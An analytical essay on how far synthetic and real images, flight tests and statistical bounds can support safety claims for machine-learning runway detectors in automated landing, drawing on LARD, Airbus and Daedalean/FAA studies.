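Generated runway images keep the geometry that handwritten digits lack, but a virtual globe or flight simulator still rendered every pixel. How much this matters depends on whether developers use the images to train a network or to test one and offer the score as evidence of safety. Published experiments support training on synthetic images fairly well. There is much less evidence on whether test scores from them can show safety, and some of it is discouraging.

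### Training and testing need different evidence

Training images do not have to look real. *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes domain randomization, in which developers vary lighting and textures so widely that real images are one more variation. If the synthetic images are useless, developers will find out by testing the network on real images before it is used in flight.

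That safeguard disappears if the test images are synthetic too. The synthetic score then has to predict the real one, and even equal failure rates don't show that the detector fails in the same situations. Suppose engineers have 10,000 real approach images and a rendering of each from the same pose, and a detector misses the runway in 200 of the real images and 200 of the renderings. If the two sets of failures are unrelated, only about four images fail in both versions. Engineers who corrected every failure they saw in the simulator might then have fixed only 2% of the failures on the real images.

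In a white paper on synthetic data for defence, Thales (2026) argues that using such data at scale requires statistical evidence that they represent real data, including evaluations that compare performance on both. Most experiments with runway images make only part of this comparison.

### Eleven detectors and five image sources

Bougacha and colleagues added new image sources to LARD partly because the existing sets lacked variety. They cite *Validating Synthetic Data for Perception in Autonomous Airport Navigation Tasks* (de Frutos Carro, Cerdán Villalonga and Barrientos Cruz, 2024) for the view that simulated data alone are inadequate for training and validating navigation systems at complex airports. The added simulators increase the variety, but all of the new images are still simulated.

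To measure how well a detector carries over from one image source to another, the team trained eleven YOLOv11 detectors with the same design and settings. Five used a single source each, five used four of the five sources, and one used all five. The team then tested every detector on images from each source, using airports outside the training set.

| Training images | Result on the test images |
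|---|---|
| X-Plane only | Good on X-Plane, poor on the other four sources; clearly the weakest overall |
| ArcGIS only, or Bing Maps only | Fairly good on each other's images; less good on the 3D simulators |
| Google Earth only | Best overall of the five single-source detectors |
| All sources but one | Closer to the all-source detector than to the single-source ones |
| All five sources | Best overall |

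Bougacha and colleagues suggest that the X-Plane detector adapted too closely to that simulator's three-dimensional runway models and their textures. ArcGIS and Bing Maps images resemble each other because both come from flat satellite photographs. Google Earth adds three-dimensional buildings and some vegetation to its satellite photographs, so its images share features with both the other virtual globes and the simulators. This probably explains why training on Google Earth images transfers best.

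The number of images cannot explain the difference between X-Plane and Google Earth, because LARD v2 kept more images from X-Plane. It may explain part of the advantage of combining all five sources, since the detector trained on all five had roughly five times as many images as a detector trained on one. Removing one source also removes 16% to 23% of the images. Training every detector on the same number of images would separate the benefit of variety from that of quantity.

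Training on more image sources also did not always help. On Flight Simulator images, the detector trained without Google Earth images did slightly better than the one trained on all sources.

Detectors trained on four image sources performed fairly well on the fifth. This is the most relevant result for a developer, because a real camera is in effect a sixth source. But all the test images were synthetic and showed clear daylight, so the experiment did not measure how performance changes between simulated images and real camera images.

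### Simulator images and real nights

Chigot and colleagues, from Airbus and research institutes in Toulouse, measured how performance changes between synthetic and real images. Their real images came from an aircraft with cameras that flew landing approaches at 27 airports in the United States. They rendered their synthetic images in X-Plane 12, at 207 airports around the world.

For training, the researchers used 1,000 real daytime images from 19 airports and 10,000 synthetic images from 199 airports. They kept the number of real images small because images from the same airport were very similar. The test sets contained 200 real daytime images and 200 real night images from the other eight airports, which did not appear in any training set. No detector was trained on real night images.

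The team compared five ways of training a standard detector, Faster R-CNN, which had already learned from a large set of everyday photographs:

- REAL used only the real images.
- SYNTH used only the synthetic images.
- MIX drew at random from both sets together, so about one image in eleven was real.
- SAMPLER drew equal numbers of real and synthetic images at each training step.
- CARE also drew equal numbers, and added a method of domain adaptation, which means reducing the difference between how a network represents synthetic and real images.

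CARE works on features, the numbers that a network computes from the part of an image that contains an object. A network trained on both kinds of image might compute quite different features for a simulated runway and a real one. What it learned from simulated runways at night might then be of little use on real ones. CARE discourages this with an extra term in the training penalty:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{detection}} + \lambda\, \ell_{\text{align}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

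The first term is the detector's usual penalty for wrong boxes. The second grows with the distance between the features of synthetic and real runways, so training makes those features more similar.

The team ran the comparison twice, first with 10,000 synthetic daytime images and then with 5,000 daytime and 5,000 night images. The scores are mAP50:95 percentages on real images.

| Training method | Day, after synthetic day images | Day, after synthetic day and night images | Night, after synthetic day and night images |
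|---|---|---|---|
| REAL | 58.6 | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| SYNTH | 59.0 | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| MIX | 65.3 | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| SAMPLER | 64.0 | 64.7 | 42.0 |
| CARE | 63.7 | 67.5 | 43.8 |

In daylight, detectors trained only on simulator images did about as well as those trained on the small set of real ones, and detectors trained on a mixture scored five to nine points higher than those trained only on real images. At night, training with synthetic images almost tripled the score. This is good evidence for using synthetic images in training, since the tests used real images from airports that none of the detectors had seen.

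The cause of the improvement at night is less certain, because SYNTH differed from REAL both in its night images and in having ten times as many airports. A night score for a detector trained only on synthetic daytime images would show how much each difference contributed, but Chigot and colleagues don't give one.

The evidence for domain adaptation is weak. CARE beat simple mixing by 0.7 points by day and 0.4 at night in the second run, but did worse in the first. With 25 similar images from each of eight airports, differences this small could easily be chance. Drawing equal numbers of real and synthetic images may also have hurt performance. Over 10,000 training steps of eight images, SAMPLER and CARE used each real image about 40 times, compared with about seven for MIX, which makes memorisation more likely. The Swedish team that rendered recorded approaches to Lisbon also found that training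 on synthetic images first helped, but translating them into a more realistic style generally did not. According to Chigot and colleagues, that team tried the translation on road scenes.

Even the best detector scored 24 points lower at night than by day. Simulated night images would have to reproduce this drop to support a safety claim. The study does not report scores on synthetic test images, so success in training does not show whether tests in X-Plane would have predicted the drop.

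### What LARD's real footage can test

Outside researchers can make some of this comparison with the real images in LARD, which Ducoffe and colleagues took, with permission, from landing videos on YouTube. The 103 hand-labelled images in the first version show 38 runways at 36 airports, mostly through a cockpit window. They consist of nominal cases, edge cases, and a domain adaptation set showing five runways that also appear in the synthetic training images.

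These images can be used to test whether a detector trained on synthetic images still finds runways in real ones. Five runways appear in both the synthetic and real sets, so the two kinds of image can be compared on the same runways.

LARD's training set contains no real images. YOLO-RWY, a detector that Bougacha and colleagues list among the work built on LARD, gives an idea of how much performance drops on real images.

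| LARD test images | mAP50:95 of YOLO-RWY |
|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.760 |
| Real, nominal cases | 0.611 |
| Real, edge cases | 0.413 |

The synthetic score was about a quarter higher than the score on ordinary real images, and more than four fifths higher than the score on edge cases. Part of the gap probably comes from errors in the labels. If a person marks a runway's box one pixel too far to the right and one pixel too low, and the box measures 25 by 25 pixels, a perfect prediction has an IoU of only 0.85 with that label. That fails the two strictest of the ten thresholds, so even a perfect detector would score at most 0.8 on such images. Chigot and colleagues had a similar problem. They labelled their real images automatically from GPS positions, and they warn that miscalibration or clouds in front of the runway can cause errors.

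The videos are much less useful for testing the later stages of a landing system. They come with no information about the lens or the aircraft's position, so nobody can compare a computed pose with the true one or check whether the aircraft was inside the approach cone. Someone who identified the runway could in principle calculate the pose and focal length from its four corners, but at long range a one-pixel error in the hand-marked corners would shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres.

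Mixing real images with synthetic ones can also hide how well a detector works on the real ones. The first LARD test set has 2,315 images, of which about 4% are real. A detector that succeeded on 98% of the synthetic images and half of the real ones would still succeed on about 96% of the whole set. Zouzou and colleagues measured mAP on synthetic images only, and used the mixed test set for a method that enlarges each predicted box by a margin calculated from earlier errors. A margin that has to work for 95% of such a mixed set can fail on nearly every real image and still meet its target. Reporting results on real images separately, as was done for YOLO-RWY, avoids this problem.

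### The Florida flights of 2021

The joint project of Daedalean and the FAA had far more real data. Balduzzi and colleagues used over 200,000 real images and over 30,000 synthetic ones for the network that measures the runway's outline. The real images came from 14 airports in Europe and the United States. Trained staff labelled each one by hand in about 20 seconds, or about 1,100 hours in total. The synthetic images came from Daedalean's own renderer, which can add sensor noise and lens effects to match the camera.

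The team tested the network on several sets of about 2,000 images each. The table below shows its error in locating the runway threshold, one of six quantities the network estimates, at one point during training. The last column gives the share of true values within one standard deviation of the estimate, which should be about 68%.

| Images | Median error | Error exceeded in 5% of images | Within one standard deviation |
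|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.8 px | 7.1 px | 87% |
| Real, picked at random from the same flights as the training images | 1.6 px | 18.3 px | 76% |
| Real, new approaches to a known runway at Buochs | 1.1 px | 31.9 px | 80% |
| Real, new approaches to a known runway in Florida | 1.8 px | 12.9 px | 63% |
| Real, new approaches to a known runway at Brno | 5.8 px | 51.6 px | 28% |
| Real, runways left out of training | 17.3 px | 312.5 px | 27% |

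Results on the synthetic images would have predicted performance at a new airport very poorly. The median error there was about twenty times the synthetic one, and the network was badly overconfident, although it had seemed slightly too cautious on synthetic images. Rendering is probably not the main cause, since the median error on real images from the training flights was only twice the synthetic one. Most of the increase came with the unfamiliar runways. A synthetic set made up only of runways left out of training might have revealed the same weakness without a flight, but the team did not have one.

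Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the network had memorised some aspects of the training runways. They also state that the score on the synthetic set does not indicate how the final system will perform in the real world, though they think such a set can show how close the simulated data are to real data. Because the system was still being designed, they used the validation images instead of collecting a separate test set.

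On 31 March 2021, the team flew the system in a Cessna 182 with FAA staff on board. The summary lists eighteen approaches, but the appendix has plots for twenty. The first approach was to a runway with 25 earlier approaches in the training data. The system began giving guidance about 3.5 km out and stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track most of the way.

The main account describes seven approaches to two parallel runways at Vero Beach that were absent from the training data. The system performed well on five. On the other two, it detected several runways at once, failed to select the right one, reported very high uncertainty and gave no guidance. AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* (2022), a company press release, adds that the system detected a runway it had not been trained on from almost 5 km away, which is encouraging, although detecting a runway is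 easier than measuring it.

The appendix records two worse cases, in which the system locked on to something outside the runway and gave false guidance. The check for unfamiliar images was off that day because it was unfinished. According to Balduzzi and colleagues, the later version easily detects the situation and gives no guidance.

These flights tested the network, the camera, the onboard computer and the runway database together, which no image set could do. Several of the problems would not have appeared in a test on LARD v2.

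| Problem in flight | Would LARD v2 images have revealed it? |
|---|---|
| A parallel runway came into view first and the system found no clear target | Probably, since most of its airports have several runways |
| The system briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway | Probably not, because the aircraft was cruising between airports |
| The database had the wrong runway width, so the estimated distance and height were too small | No, because the labels use corners measured separately in each source |
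| The system lost the runway in sharp turns, because the slow computer ran the detector only every 1.4 seconds | No, because it consists of separate still images |
| FAA pilots could see the runway in the evening when the system did not detect it | No, because all its images show good daylight |

The evening failures also depended on the camera. It had a fixed aperture and a maximum exposure of 5 milliseconds, so its images were darker than what the pilots saw. A simulator that reproduced the sunset perfectly but ignored the exposure limit would have overestimated the vision system's performance.

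The flights could not show whether the guidance was accurate enough to land on, because the team compared it with GPS positions that had an assigned uncertainty of 10 m. The system measures the vertical angle from a point 1,000 m beyond the runway threshold. When the aircraft is 1,000 m before the threshold, 10 m of height corresponds to about 0.3 degrees, nearly half of the 0.7 degrees that an ILS glideslope covers on either side.

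### Can several renderers stand in for reality?

Flights are expensive, and consistent performance across image sources could plausibly replace some of them. The five LARD v2 sources differ in colours, textures and lighting, but they show the same runways from the same positions. A detector that works equally well on all of them presumably relies on what they have in common, mainly the shape and markings of the runway, which a real camera should also record.

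The weakness of this argument is that the sources can also have errors in common. For a given detector, the score $s_j$ on source $j$ can be written as

$$s_j = r + c + e_j$$

where $r$ is the score on real flights, $c$ is the error that all the sources share, and $e_j$ is the error specific to source $j$. Averaging over many sources makes the specific errors tend to cancel, and the spread between the scores shows roughly how large they are. The shared error stays in the average however many sources there are, and only real images can measure it.

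LARD v2's image sources are similar in several ways. All of them show clear daylight, and Bougacha and colleagues describe no step for adding sensor noise, motion blur or an exposure limit. The three virtual globes use photographs taken from high above, while an approaching aircraft sees the runway at an angle of about three degrees. At that angle, low sun on wet tarmac can produce glare that an overhead photograph does not contain. Microsoft Flight Simulator also takes much of its ground imagery from Bing Maps, so those two sources are less independent than they appear.

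The two X-Plane results also suggest that a detector's performance on other renderers may be a poor guide to its performance on camera images. Training on X-Plane alone transferred poorly to the other LARD v2 sources, yet Chigot and colleagues found that it worked about as well on real daytime images as training on a small set of similar real images. The two findings are compatible, because the detectors and images differed and the real set, with 1,000 images, was a low standard to match.

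This would be easy to check, because Bougacha and colleagues have released their eleven detectors and LARD's real images are public. Running them on those images would show whether the detectors that transfer best between renderers also perform best on real runways. If the two rankings were very different, there would be little reason to accept agreement between renderers as a substitute for real flights.

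If a detector gives different answers for the same pose in different renderers, its answer depends on details such as texture or lighting. Such disagreement is more useful than agreement, which cannot establish that the detector is robust. It can help disprove a claim of robustness and help a developer find weak points before any flight.

### Rendering the flights that took place

The most direct way to find out whether synthetic tests predict real failures is to render flights that an aircraft has already flown. Ducoffe and colleagues show a single pair of this kind, a frame from a landing video beside a synthetic copy, with different weather in the two. The LARD v2 generator accepts lists of recorded poses, so a developer could produce such pairs in large numbers:

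1. Fly approaches with a calibrated camera and record the exact pose for every image.
2. Render each pose with the same lens settings, date and time, and with matching weather where the simulator allows it.
3. Run the same network on both versions of each image.
4. Count how many of the real failures also occur in the rendering, separately for each distance and light condition.

A comparison of average scores doesn't show how many real failures the rendering reproduces. Engineers could reasonably search for further failures in the simulator if it reproduced nine out of ten. If it reproduced only one in ten, a good synthetic score would be almost worthless as safety evidence, even if it equaled the real score.

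Airbus has the means to do this. Acubed's *The Promise of Synthetic Data and Simulation to Accelerate Autonomous Flight* describes how engineers validate synthetic data using an aircraft that carries cameras and sensors to different airports. Chigot and colleagues have already used images of this kind, with position data, to compare training methods.

The position record would have to be better than the one in Florida. With the LARD 2.0 camera, an error of 10 m to one side moves the runway by about nine pixels at 1,000 m, so the rendering would show a noticeably different view. Weather is also hard to match, because an airport weather report does not describe the haze or the wet patches on a particular runway. A good detector also fails rarely, which leaves few failures to compare. If it misses the runway in one real image in a thousand, 10,000 pairs contain only about ten real failures,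 and many of those may come from the same approach.

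## How much reliability can testing establish?

A good landing system rarely fails, so engineers need a great many trials to show how rare its failures are. They first have to define a failure, for example a position error that stays above a set limit for two seconds. Suppose the system fails on a share $p$ of approaches. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent approaches is $(1-p)^n$. At 95% confidence, the engineers can rule out every value of $p$ that would make a clean result less likely than 5%:

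$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ trials without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Supporting a claim of one failure in 100,000 approaches takes about 300,000 failure-free trials. Supporting one in a billion, the figure regulators use for catastrophic failures, takes about three billion. A single failure raises the bound to $4.7/n$, and two raise it to $6.3/n$.

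The system also has to be much more reliable than the claim requires to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, it will fail three times on average in 300,000 approaches, and it has only a 1 in 20 chance of completing them all without a failure. For a 90% chance of no failures, the true rate has to be about 1 in 2.8 million.

### Images, approaches and flight hours

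The landing approach is a better unit for measuring reliability than the images researchers usually count or the flight hours regulators count, because a landing system gets one chance per flight to guide the aircraft down. The table is based on an assumed 80-second approach, from 6,000 m to 280 m before the runway threshold, with 30 images a second.

| Claimed failure rate per approach | Clean approaches needed | Time on approach | Images |
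|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 67 hours | 7.2 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 6,700 hours | 720 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 67 million hours | 7.2 trillion |

If an average flight lasts two hours, a limit of one failure per billion flight hours allows two failures per billion approaches. Showing that a system meets this limit would take 1.5 billion approaches without a failure, or almost 40 years of the world's commercial flights.

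An airline could collect approaches more cheaply by recording images on ordinary flights without letting the system steer. Fifty aircraft making four landings a day each would reach 300,000 approaches in about four years. The network would have to stay unchanged throughout, because a retrained network starts with no test record. Engineers can run the recorded images through the new network, but any images they used to correct the old one no longer count as unseen test data.

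Someone also has to label each image with the right answer. Balduzzi and colleagues estimated that a million labelled images would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, at six images a second, plus six weeks of work for 20 annotators. At 30 images a second, nine hours of flight would be enough, but the images would be less varied.

### Why images are not independent trials

The $3/n$ rule assumes that the result of one trial gives no information about the next. Successive images from one approach break this assumption. Balduzzi and colleagues compared their network's errors at different times and found that errors about three seconds apart were unrelated. At six images a second, about 18 successive images therefore count as one trial. A million failure-free images would count as about 56,000 trials, and the bound would rise from 3 in a million to 54 in a million.

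Ignoring the correlation between misses in successive images leads to absurdly low estimates of how often long runs of misses occur. If a detector misses the runway in 1% of images and the misses are independent, the chance of 18 misses in a row is one in $10^{36}$. If misses come in blocks of three seconds, a run that long could be almost as common as a single missed image.

Errors can also persist from one approach to the next. Balduzzi and colleagues left one runway out of their reliability calculation because the network's errors there were consistently biased, probably for lack of training data. A thousand more images of that runway would mostly repeat the same error. Leaving it out simplified the example, but a reliability estimate has to include such runways.

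The choice of unit can change a result greatly. The test half of LARD v2, the synthetic runway set from Toulouse, has about 55,000 images of about 130 airports. Suppose a detector found every runway in every image.

| Unit counted as one trial | Clean trials | Upper limit on the share that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 55,000 | 0.005% |
| Pose, rendered by up to five sources | 14,700 | 0.02% |
| Runway and landing direction | 490 | 0.6% |
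| Airport | 130 | 2.3% |

The results suggest a failure rate below about 5 in 100,000 if each image counts as a test, but if each airport counts as one test, the engineers can conclude only that the detector has trouble at fewer than 2.3% of airports.

This clean result is hypothetical, because real detectors, including those that Bougacha and colleagues trained, miss some runways. The airports are also not a random sample, so even the 2.3% would apply only to busy airports with good satellite images.

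The right unit depends on how strongly results at the same airport resemble each other. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people from each household, and they use an effective number of trials:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of images per airport, about 420, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results at one airport. Each image counts as a separate trial if $\rho$ is 0, while all the images from one airport count as a single trial if $\rho$ is 1. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces 55,000 images to about 1,300 trials and gives a limit of 0.24%. The developer can't estimate $\rho$ from a test with no failures, because the estimate depends on how failures cluster by airport. The developer has to estimate it from the failures of earlier networks or assume the worst case, $\rho = 1$.

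More images of the same 130 airports would not lower the 2.3% figure. To show that the detector has trouble at fewer than 1 airport in 1,000, engineers would need 3,000 airports drawn at random, and Airbus aircraft use only about 4,000. A better solution is to list the airports where the system may operate and test it at every one. The developer then makes no claim about untested airports, and the remaining uncertainty concerns light, weather and the aircraft's path at the tested ones. Approaches flown on the same afternoon still have similar conditions, so they should be spread over different days and seasons.

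### How often each condition occurs

An operational profile is a statement of how often each condition occurs in service. If condition $i$ occurs on a share $\pi_i$ of approaches and the system fails on a share $p_i$ of those, its overall failure rate is

$$p = \sum_i \pi_i\, p_i$$

Suppose the system fails on 1 in 100,000 ordinary approaches, but on 1 in 100 with low sun on a wet runway. If those conditions occur on 1 approach in 1,000, the overall failure rate is about 2 in 100,000. At an airport where they occur on 1 approach in 50, the same system fails on about 21 in 100,000. A reliability figure is therefore incomplete without a profile of how often such conditions occur.

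LARD v2 spreads its poses evenly over the approach cone, so it does not follow any realistic profile. In principle, engineers can correct for this by giving each image a weight. If $\pi(x)$ is the probability density of pose $x$ in service and $q(x)$ its density in the image set, then

$$w(x) = \frac{\pi(x)}{q(x)}, \qquad \hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j)\,F_j, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w(x_j)\right)^2}{\sum_j w(x_j)^2}$$

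where $F_j$ is 1 if the system fails on image $j$ and 0 otherwise. Common poses get large weights and unusual ones get small weights.

Reweighting the test poses to match service conditions greatly reduces the effective sample size when several parameters vary at once. Suppose that in service the descent angle follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 7% of LARD v2's range, or 0.24 degrees. Reweighting for this angle alone leaves an effective sample about a quarter the size of the original. If the lateral angle, yaw, pitch and roll are equally concentrated and all five parameters are independent, the fraction falls to $(1/4)^5$, or about one thousandth, which reduces the 14,700 test poses to an effective sample of about 14.

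It is far easier to render new images from recorded flights that follow the profile.

Neither kind of weighting helps with conditions that have no images. Balduzzi and colleagues divided the range of each of three position parameters into ten steps, which gave 1,000 cells, and found data in about 700. Most of the empty cells were positions that are dangerous to fly. Their images also included no runways wider than 50 m, and too few showed bad weather or desert surroundings. If aircraft enter empty cells on 1 approach in 500, the bound on the overall failure rate cannot fall below 1 in 500, because tests in the other cells cannot rule out that the system fails on all of those approaches. The developer can fill the empty cells with synthetic images or make sure that the system switches off inside them.

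### Guarantees from learning theory

Testing would be less of a burden if a network's performance on its training images guaranteed its performance on new ones. Statistical learning theory provides guarantees of this form:

$$P\big(E_{\text{out}} - E_{\text{in}} < \varepsilon\big) > 1 - \delta$$

$E_{\text{in}}$ is the average error on the training images, and $E_{\text{out}}$ is the average error on all images from the same distribution. A generalisation bound guarantees that the difference between them, the generalisation gap, stays below $\varepsilon$, except with a small probability $\delta$ that the training images happened to be misleading. The first CoDANN report by EASA and Daedalean discussed such bounds for landing systems, and Balduzzi and colleagues summarise its findings.

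Classical bounds depend on how flexible the network is. The usual measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension $d$, the largest number of examples that a network design can label in every possible way by adjusting its weights. One standard version for right-or-wrong answers is

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{d\left(\ln\frac{2n}{d} + 1\right) + \ln\frac{4}{\delta}}{n}}$$

For a large network, $d$ is at least on the order of the number of weights. Boeing's keypoint network has about two million weights, few by current standards. With $d$ at two million, the network could fit 55,000 training images even if their labels were random, so a good training score alone does not guarantee accuracy on new images. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to one percentage point would take about 270 billion independent training images. Balduzzi and colleagues describe such bounds as usually vacuous for deep networks, meaning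 that the guaranteed error is no lower than the worst possible error.

Newer bounds use properties of the trained network, such as how far engineers can compress it without changing its answers. They are better but still very loose. In an example Balduzzi and colleagues cite, the bound guaranteed an accuracy of just over 5% on a large set of everyday photographs, while the measured accuracy was 65%. The researchers therefore recommend using these bounds to detect a needlessly complex network and a large test set to estimate performance.

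They divided each error by the uncertainty the network had predicted for it. They calculated that if a million test images gave the same results as their validation images, the true average of these scaled errors would almost certainly lie within 0.03 of the measured average.

That is a tight limit on the average, but safety depends on rare large errors. If the scaled errors follow a standard normal distribution, about 1 in 1.7 million is larger than five. If 1% of the images are harder and have errors three times as widely spread, the overall standard deviation rises by only 4%, but about 1 error in 1,000 is larger than five. Balduzzi and colleagues found that their network's errors were close to a normal distribution overall and departed from it mostly at the extremes. A developer who extrapolates from the average to the extremes could therefore underestimate the rate of large errors by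 a factor of a thousand.

Bounds based on test images must also account for repeated use of a test set, which Cima and colleagues warn about. If a team tests $k$ networks and may choose any that passes without a failure, the limit rises from $\ln 20/n$ to $\ln(20k)/n$. For 20 networks, the limit only doubles, from about $3/n$ to about $6/n$, but this correction works only if the team counts every network it tests and does not train on the failures it finds.

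### Margins from conformal prediction

Zouzou and colleagues applied conformal prediction to runway boxes. This method gives a guarantee without assuming that errors follow a normal distribution, and it works with any trained detector. It has four steps:

1. Run the detector on a calibration set, which consists of labelled images not used in training, and match each predicted box with a true one.
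2. For each side of the box, record how far the predicted side would have to move outwards to reach the true side. The number is negative if the predicted side is already outside.
3. Choose an acceptable failure share $\alpha$ and divide it equally among the four sides. For each side, find the margin that would have been large enough in all but about $\alpha/4$ of the cases.
4. Add these four margins to every new box.

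The enlarged box contains the whole runway with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. The proof requires only that the calibration images and the new image be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. The new error is therefore equally likely to take any rank among all the errors. With 999 calibration boxes and $\alpha = 0.3$, the margin for each side is the 925th smallest calibration error for that side, and a new error exceeds it at most 7.5% of the time. The probability that the error exceeds the margin on at least one of the four sides is therefore at most 30%.

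The team tested two YOLO detectors on the first LARD set. They expressed the margins as a fixed number of pixels or as a share of the box's width and height. They introduced conformal mean average precision (C-mAP), which counts a box as correct only if it passes the usual IoU threshold and contains the entire runway.

| Detector | Margin | Mean margin per side | Boxes containing the whole runway | mAP | C-mAP |
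|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | None | – | – | 96.9% | 0.8% |
| YOLOv5 | Fixed | 8.8 px | 77.1% | 92.7% | 56.9% |
| YOLOv5 | Proportional | 12.2 px | 75.9% | 96.2% | 55.8% |
| YOLOv6 | None | – | – | 98.1% | 1.3% |
| YOLOv6 | Fixed | 7.0 px | 75.7% | 95.1% | 55.8% |
| YOLOv6 | Proportional | 9.9 px | 73.9% | 96.7% | 52.7% |

The detectors without margins had excellent mAP scores, but their boxes almost always cut off part of the runway. Adding margins corrected this in about three quarters of cases and lowered mAP slightly. Coverage was above the 70% target partly because dividing $\alpha$ by four is cautious. Errors on different sides often occur in the same box, so fewer than 30% of boxes cut off part of the runway.

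A failure share of 30% is useful for demonstrating the method but far too high for landing. Lowering it requires more data, as it does under the $3/n$ rule. The calibration set must have at least $4/\alpha - 1$ boxes, because with fewer, no margin is large enough to support the guarantee. For a failure share of 1 in 100,000, that means about 400,000 boxes. Even if Zouzou and colleagues had used all 2,315 test images of the first LARD set for calibration, they could not have guaranteed a failure share below about 0.17%.

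The guarantee also covers only boxes that the team could match to a runway, so it excludes runways that the detector misses, which have no box to enlarge. The guarantee is an average over all images, so failures can be concentrated at long range or at one airport. Exchangeability fails if the calibration images are synthetic and the new ones come from a camera, or if the new airport is unlike those in the calibration images. Zouzou and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on calibration data that match the conditions of use.

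### Searching for failures in a simulator

Random testing is an inefficient way to find rare failures. *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* uses a directed search instead. A University of Michigan team wrote the requirements for a landing as logical formulas and checked these against two real flights, one airliner flight and one private flight. The team then used a tool called Breach to search for conditions under which a simulated landing violates the requirements.

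Tools of this kind calculate how close each landing came to a violation. If the aircraft must stay within 10 m of the centreline, and $y(t)$ is its distance to one side at time $t$, the score is

$$r = \min_t \big(10 - |y(t)|\big)$$

A negative score $r$ is a violation. The tool varies the conditions to lower $r$, so it can approach a failure step by step rather than find one by chance. The Michigan setup runs the complete loop of camera, network, autopilot and aircraft in X-Plane, so it can expose faults that tests on single images would miss. It covers the last 800 m before one runway in Ann Arbor, without wind.

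Such a search concentrates on difficult conditions, so its results do not give a failure rate. Finding 40 violations in 1,000 landings does not imply a 4% failure rate in operation. The $3/n$ rule does not apply when the search finds no violations, because the rule assumes that landings are sampled from the operational profile. Engineers can reweight the results to recover a rate only if they know the probability that the search would select each landing.

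Random landings in a simulator do give an estimate of the success rate in that simulator. Rasul and Yoon (2026), in *Bayesian Data Augmentation for DNN Retraining with Binomial Outcomes*, trained a network to find helipads for a drone. They repeatedly changed how much the training images varied in scale and brightness, retrained the network and counted successful landings in a simulator. They treated the landings as independent trials with a fixed chance of success, an assumption similar to the one used to derive $3/n$. More landings narrow the confidence interval, but only for the success rate under the simulator's scenery, lighting and starting positions.

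The difference between simulated and real performance can be included in the bound. Let $p_{\text{syn}}$ be the failure rate on rendered approaches, and let $g$ be the share of approaches on which the system fails in reality but passes in the rendering. Then

$$p_{\text{real}} \le p_{\text{syn}} + g$$

Engineers can make the uncertainty in $p_{\text{syn}}$ very small by testing on many synthetic images. To limit $g$, they need real approaches, each paired with its rendering. If $m$ pairs show no such mismatch, $g$ is below about $3/m$. Showing that $g$ is below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 real approaches, as many as they would need without renderings. Unless engineers can justify further assumptions about how the two kinds of image differ, synthetic images do not reduce the number of real approaches needed to support a claimed failure rate. They do help developers find and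 correct faults before the real test, which makes the system more likely to pass.

### A detector and a monitor together

An error that a monitor catches does much less harm than one that goes unnoticed. Balduzzi and colleagues assessed both kinds of error for a system that advises a pilot and for an aircraft that lands itself. In both, they class detected wrong guidance as a minor failure, since another way to land is available. They class undetected wrong guidance as a major failure for the advisory system, because the pilot can look out of the window, and as a catastrophic failure for the aircraft that lands itself.

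The probability of an undetected error is

$$P(\text{undetected error}) = P(\text{error}) \times P(\text{monitor silent} \mid \text{error})$$

If the network makes a dangerous error on 1 approach in 1,000 and the monitor fails to detect 1 in 10,000 of those errors, an undetected error occurs on 1 approach in 10 million.

| Quantity | Claim | Clean trials needed | What counts as a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
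| Network error | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | An approach drawn from the operational profile |
| Silent monitor, given an error | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | A network error of a kind that occurs in service |
| Undetected error, tested directly | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | An approach with the complete system |

Testing the two parts separately seems to take about 900 times fewer trials, but it requires 30,000 network errors. If the network makes one error per thousand approaches, collecting them in flight takes 30 million approaches, as many as the direct test requires. To keep 95% confidence in the product, each part also needs a slightly stricter test, with $3.7/n$ in place of $3/n$.

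The saving is therefore real only if engineers can produce errors artificially. They can move the predicted corners, feed the network the wrong runway, or use failures found by searching in the simulator. The result depends on whether these errors resemble those that occur in service. For example, Valentin and colleagues tested their geometric check on a single fault, and repeating that fault thirty thousand times would establish very little about any other.

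Published monitors also have error rates far above 1 in 10,000. Balduzzi and colleagues tested a monitor for unfamiliar images on their validation images and a collection of false detections. At the threshold they chose, its precision was 98.6% and its recall 96.4%. These figures are for single images. A monitor that combines many images could do better, but only to the extent that its mistakes do not persist from one image to the next.

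A common cause that produces an error and silences the monitor does the most damage to the calculation. Let $c$ be the share of errors with such a cause, and $s$ the chance that the monitor stays silent for any other error. Then

$$P(\text{monitor silent} \mid \text{error}) = c + (1-c)\,s$$

If $s$ is 1 in 10,000 and $c$ is 1%, the monitor misses about 1 error in 100. Undetected errors then occur on 1 approach in 100,000, a hundred times the rate given by the simple product. The original figure would hold only if common causes accounted for far fewer than 1 error in 10,000.

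In a landing system, several plausible faults could cause both the pose calculation and the monitor that checks it to fail. A parallel runway of the same size would pass a check on the runway's shape, and a wrong width in the runway database would affect both the pose calculation and any check that uses the same database. Balduzzi and colleagues include wrong database dimensions, a lock on the wrong runway and a wrong selection by the crew in their analysis of how undetected false guidance could arise. Engineers can search for such common causes and remove them, for example by taking the monitor's data from a separate source, but no feasible number of ordinary trials would show that none are left.

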